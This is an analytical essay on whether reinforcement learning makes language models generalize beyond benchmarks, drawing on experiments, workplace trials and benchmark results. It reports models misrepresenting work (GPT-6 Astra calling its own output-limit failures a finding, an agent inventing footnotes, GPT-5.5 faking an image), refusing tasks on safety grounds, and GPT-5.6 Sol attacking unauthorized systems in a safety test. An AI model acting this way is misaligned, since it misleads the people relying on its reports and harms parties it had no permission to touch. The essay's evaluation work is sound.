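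The same habit also hurt performance when BabyAI was only one part of the training. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3% at shopping, but only 23.0% after further training in BabyAI. A company that adds environments without checking their side effects can make its model worse at other tasks.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Meta, found more general harm. The team took a small Llama model that already had some practice at the tasks, trained it with RL in each of four environments separately, and tested it each time in the other three. All twelve scores were lower than before the RL. For instance, training on household tasks raised the model's score on those tasks by 60.6 points but cut its score on similar tasks in a simulated laboratory from 18% to 10%. This is close to Sutskever's "whimsical" explanation that RL itself makes a model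 too narrow.

Both studies trained a model on ALFWorld's household tasks and tested it on WebShop, with opposite results. The score rose by about 6 points for Xi and colleagues and fell by about 8 for Liu and colleagues. They used different models, and Liu and colleagues' model had already practised shopping, so its score had further to fall. Whatever the reason, RL doesn't seem to have a single rate of transfer to other tasks.

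Small changes to an environment can matter as much as the choice of environment. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, such as the color of a wall, so that it had to pick out what mattered. Before RL, the model scored 21.9% on household tasks. After training on shopping, it scored 17.0% without the added details and 25.8% with them. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, preserved other skills better than training on the realistic household tasks did. With only four environments, this is only weak evidence against judging an environment by how much it looks like real work.

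### What variety adds

AI companies train their models in more than one environment, so experiments that vary the number of environments are a better test of Amodei's view. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments, which are programs that generate problems and check the answers, on tasks such as sorting lists, Sudoku and calculus. They set 50 aside for testing and trained versions of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each model did better on the unseen 50 as the number of training environments grew. More problems of the same kind could not have produced this improvement, since a single environment already generates an unlimited number.

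Zeng and colleagues then took a small model that had stopped improving and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing its original training instead raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing power. They designed the environments to teach reasoning and did not model them on those benchmarks, though some came from programming contests. This is the best experimental support for Amodei's view, and it suggests that a company can raise its benchmark scores without imitating the benchmarks.

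*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports an experiment that resembles Sutskever's example of the contest programmer. One copy of a small Llama model was trained on 25,000 real contest problems, and another on 20,000 artificial problems from four different coding environments. The second copy did better at mathematics, which neither set of problems covered. It also solved more contest problems when allowed ten attempts at each, so the more varied training did little harm to its contest programming.

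How far this continues is unclear. *EnvFactory*, a 2026 paper, reports that models used software tools better after training in 75 environments than in 50, and better still with 85. It treats the smaller second gain as a sign of diminishing returns. But the second step added only 10 environments, while the first added 25, so one would expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns.

Nearly all of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model learns more in pre-training, so RL may have more to bring out. Companies also run RL for much longer, which gives a model more time to specialize. We can't tell from small-scale results which effect is stronger. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a Chinese company's report on a much larger model, describes a rare test at scale. RL on artificial tasks alone brought substantial gains on three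 outside benchmarks for agents (models that act through software tools). This is good evidence of transfer beyond the training tasks, although the benchmarks test the same general kind of work as those tasks.

### Skills that companies can't train directly

None of these experiments measures judgment. Researchers could test it directly by training one copy of a model on benchmark-like bugs and another on varied programming work, then asking experienced programmers to maintain the code from each without knowing which copy wrote it. Without such a test, people are arguing mostly from what they expect.

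Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, debated the question with Patel in August 2026, in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Patel argued that models had become so good at coding largely because companies paid experts to put their judgment into RL environments and worked examples. He didn't see where the equivalent would come from for running a chip factory or getting a bill through Congress. As a sign of what expert data is worth, he cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, which builds RL environments.

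Greenblatt thought that expert labor mattered less than knowing which environments to build, and that AI now does much of the building. He estimated that the leading companies spend ten or twenty times as much on computing as on data. Patel answered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is a tiny share of it. Patel was right that spending shares can't settle this, but neither can the price of Mechanize.

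Greenblatt also bet that training environments picked at random for Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would look very different from the way people use it. In his view, the model handles real use through transfer from those environments, together with a small amount of realistic data. If he is right, models generalize much better than Sutskever suggests, but he was guessing about what the environments contain.

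He expects the same to work for jobs that no environment covers. A company would train a model in many situations where it has to work out what is going on and learn quickly from its mistakes. The model could then learn to be an engineer at the chipmaker TSMC by doing the job. Patel doubted this and said a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a quick learner with time to practise and talk to people would do a pretty good job. He said models already show some of this ability. In an hour, a model can understand a large program about as well as a person can after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

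Greenblatt's best evidence is that models seem to have improved a great deal since GPT-4 in almost every field, even those where work is hard to grade. This would be surprising if training helped only with the tasks trained on. But over the same period, companies also improved pre-training and trained models on people's ratings of their answers, so the improvement can't all be credited to RL on checkable tasks.

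Patel still worried that developers might not find out whether the skills had transferred, because nobody can simulate a trade negotiation or a year of running a business. Greenblatt suggested keeping some kinds of task out of training and watching how models handle a few days of unfamiliar work in the real world. He added that AI could transform the world through research and engineering alone, even if it stayed mediocre at politics. That may be true, but Sutskever could accept it without changing his mind about how well models generalize, because it concerns how much poor generalization would matter.

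## Whether the gap between scores and real work supports the warning

Greenblatt's suggestion to watch models do unfamiliar work had a small precedent. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, and they failed at all three (Ho, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI, 2026).

Claude Code, a programming agent, rebuilt the web page of a complicated economic model, but many of the new page's predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that Ho would rather have rewritten from scratch, even after giving it about forty comments. The last task was to copy a finished article into two publishing systems, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. One agent struggled even to copy and paste the text, and another copied it but made up the footnotes. Ho had picked tasks he expected to be hard and spent at most an hour on each, so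 a more patient user might have got further.

Epoch AI ran a larger trial in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

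### Why 65% can mean a rejected piece of work

The requirements came from a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee's work, and some matter far more than others. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A report like that could meet many of the requirements, such as working code and clear charts, and still have the wrong main conclusion.

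An employer who receives such a report also has to find the bad third, which usually takes someone who could have done the work. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

A model's average score can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes on ordinary benchmarks too. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 300 experts to build Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 averaged 40.5% but passed only 22.0% of the tasks, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. OpenAI later reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. That figure is probably also an average, because the 48.7% OpenAI gives for Fable 5 is closer to that model's earlier average than to its pass rate. It therefore doesn't mean that Astra can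 complete most of the tasks.

Hong and colleagues also removed a basic charting task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The 65% score therefore covers the work that remained difficult.

In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two new ones, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees, although the two new models lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous high. So a gap remains between scores and real work, at least at one small research organization with demanding standards.

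### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index covers many more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, human judges compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

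When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Companies have released stronger models since, so the current rate is probably higher.

GPT-5.2's scores varied widely with the choice of test. Epoch AI noted in February that the model matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI made from realistic tasks in many occupations. On the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects, it scored 2.5%. Part of the difference must come from the work itself, because many of the freelance projects require software for video or 3D design. Even so, the GDPval result was a very poor guide to whether GPT-5.2 could replace a typical freelancer.

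The rise to 15.8% reflects more than better models. The early agents could spend $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent criticizing its drafts. Claude Opus 4.8, which also had a critic but only $50 per project, reached 8.3%.

The rise is still evidence against an extreme version of the warning, that better benchmark scores come almost entirely from practice on benchmark-like tasks. Scale Labs keeps 230 of the projects private and uses only those for its official scores. If the extreme version were true, the acceptance rate on these projects should have stayed low, but it rose sixfold in less than a year. This rise is compatible with Sutskever's actual claim, that models are less useful than their benchmark scores suggest.

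### Unfamiliar games and unsolved problems

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark designed to be hard to prepare for. It puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%.

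OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and changed two settings. It says the changes better match real use and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, objected that the harness preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while older models in OpenAI's chart ran under less favorable conditions. This difference makes the jump from 7.8% hard to interpret. The objection is weaker against the 99.9% score, since people who use the model in OpenAI's products may get the same advantage.

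OpenAI could also have trained Astra on many invented games of the same kind, and outsiders can't check whether it did. But Astra would still have had to work out the rules of games it had never seen, which is closer to learning quickly, as Sutskever's 100-hour student does, than to recalling a standard algorithm. The team behind the benchmark called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it didn't prove general intelligence.

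Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test in one respect, because they have no answer key that could leak. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. In November, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing by its third day of work, as Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. A few days later, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. Linford (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written version.

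These results fit poorly with the analogy of the two students. Nobody would expect a student who had only drilled contest problems to prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove. Some of what the models learned from problems with known answers carried over to unsolved ones.

But mathematics is also where one would expect RL to work best. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so a company can grade huge numbers of attempts without paying a mathematician. Companies have trained heavily on mathematics for this reason. The proofs fit Amodei's view that broad RL produces general ability, but they fit Sutskever's view equally well if the ability is mostly confined to mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks but trailed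 Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The model that helped improve a famous result about primes also mistook its own output limit for a scientific finding, which is the kind of contrast that puzzled Sutskever.

Some experienced users see much less of a gap. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to Astra, tried it on every practical task its writers could think of, and called it one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. But their work is mainly software, another field where results are easy to check automatically and models are trained with a great deal of RL.

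### Other explanations of the gap

Hong and colleagues write that AIs are "sometimes trained to the benchmark" and compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. They list it as one of several causes of the gap between scores and real work, but don't estimate how much of the gap it explains. The main explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
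|---|---|
| Companies train to the benchmarks | Models do worse on unfamiliar kinds of task than on familiar ones, even when both are equally hard and equally easy to grade |
| Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade | Models do well on any clean, checkable task, including kinds that no company trained for |
| Work needs context and near-complete reliability | Models meet most of a job's requirements but seldom all of them, and improve a lot with more background and more chances to check their work |
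| Firms adopt AI slowly | Models do the work well in a direct trial, and their economic effect grows even without better models |
| Other steps become the bottleneck | Output rises sharply at the step that AI speeds up and much less at the end of the process |

Slow adoption may explain much of the modest economic impact, but it can't explain why the models failed in Epoch AI's trials, which didn't require any firm to reorganize. Missing context can't fully explain those failures either, because the models had roughly the same context as a new employee would.

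Reliability probably matters a great deal. If a job has ten requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 60% of the time. Mistakes can also be serious. While an agent was filling in Ho's made-up footnotes, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could have intervened, but having to watch an agent reduces the time it saves.

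The best evidence for the bottleneck explanation comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and get it to users, so releases could lag behind coding even if every line the model wrote were excellent.

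Training to the benchmarks is much harder to separate from the bias toward gradable tasks. Ho argued that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which restricts them to clean tasks with definite answers. RL has the same restriction. The October trial found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at work requiring judgment, as both explanations predict.

The Center for AI Safety's attempt to replace its human judges with an AI agent illustrates how hard the grading problem is. The researchers adjusted the agent until its verdicts matched people's on older models, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time. The agent then put GPT-5.5's acceptance rate at 17.9%, while the human figure was 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 included an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had faked with an image generator, though its actual 3D design was crude. To catch this, a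 judge has to open the design file in the right software and inspect it, and AI agents are still bad at that. A company that used such an agent as a grader in RL would risk rewarding fakes like this one.

Tasks that are easy to grade but unlikely to feature in training can help distinguish the two explanations. Owen and Bye (2026) describe one in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked AI agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best effort achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Difficulty of grading can't explain this shortfall, because the improvement is measured as a number. The result slightly favors Sutskever's explanation, but the agents were compared with a published success, and most ideas that human researchers try also fail.

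Another possibility, the "whimsical" one, is that RL itself makes models too narrow. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with, even though one of the models leads the group's own benchmark. They blame very heavy RL combined with poor worked examples. This is an impression from outside the company, and the two causes would be hard to separate without retraining the model.

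Finally, some benchmarks are badly made. In October, Epoch AI reported reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and didn't have enough information about the other four.

### Tests written after training

The simplest check on a high score is to write new questions that can't have been in the model's training data. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. Since its training data might have included those older flaws, OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws from the previous three months, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on these.

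Astra's 100% score on the old flaws was a poor predictor of how it would do on new ones, but the cause of the drop is unclear. Astra's training data may have included published accounts of the old flaws. The new ones may also be harder, and OpenAI notes that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 11.5% after OpenAI corrected for a limit on the number of steps, a drop of 67 points compared with Astra's 61. If OpenAI had prepared Astra for the old version much more than it prepared Sol, Astra's score should have fallen further than Sol's. Either the new flaws are harder for both models, or both were trained on material about the old ones.

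Human results would help to decide between these. Epoch AI had them when it tested models on the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and on its 2026 sequel. At the highest difficulty, Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel is easier at that level, with top human players winning an estimated 95% of games, compared with 85% in the original. Astra therefore won about a fifth as often as the best players in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel, so its skill can't consist mainly of remembered advice about the original.

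But a new edition of a benchmark can fail to detect the problem Sutskever described. If a company has trained a model on thousands of other browser flaws, that practice should help with this summer's flaws about as much as with last year's, so the score need not drop. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that testing for overly narrow training requires a different kind of task.

Private questions have the same limitation, although they stay useful for longer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, revised its index in September 2026. It added a newer version of Terminal-Bench and a test of office workflows with private tasks. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 61.2 to 60.9 on an earlier version of the index and by 53 to 47 on the revised one. If Astra's progress had come mainly from practice on the old tests, its lead should have shrunk.

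A low score on a brand-new benchmark is even less informative. Kan and colleagues launched GDPx on 1 November with 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design and law, and the best model scored 12%. They wanted the test to leave room for improvement, and some models lost points for refusing tasks on safety grounds. GDPx has no older, familiar version for comparison, so the 12% mostly measures how hard the tasks are. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% before the end of the month.

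### Keeping a whole kind of task out of training

Greenblatt's idea of keeping some kinds of task out of training would test Sutskever's claim properly. A company could exclude event planning and audio editing, for example, both from training and from the tests it uses to choose between versions of a model. It would then measure how much the finished model had improved at them. If a new round of RL raised benchmark scores by 20 points and scores on the excluded tasks by 15, the training would have generalized well. A gain of only 2 points on the excluded tasks would suggest that most of the benchmark gain was specific to the benchmarks, provided the two sets of tasks left similar room for improvement.

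Keeping a test held out takes some discipline, because a team that keeps changing its training after disappointing results turns the test into another benchmark. The team also can't train on event planning, even though that is an obvious way to make the product better at it. A company might reasonably decide to train on valuable work and hold out something its customers care less about, but then it learns less about how well the model does the work that matters to them.

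Safety tests can lose their value in the same way. An incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to build a new test for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task will attack something it has no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not say whether Astra's training included similar situations. If it did, the result is good evidence of how Astra behaves in that kind of situation but much weaker evidence of its restraint elsewhere. Customers soon find out if a company overestimates a model's skill, but an overestimate of its restraint might go unnoticed until the model does something harmful.
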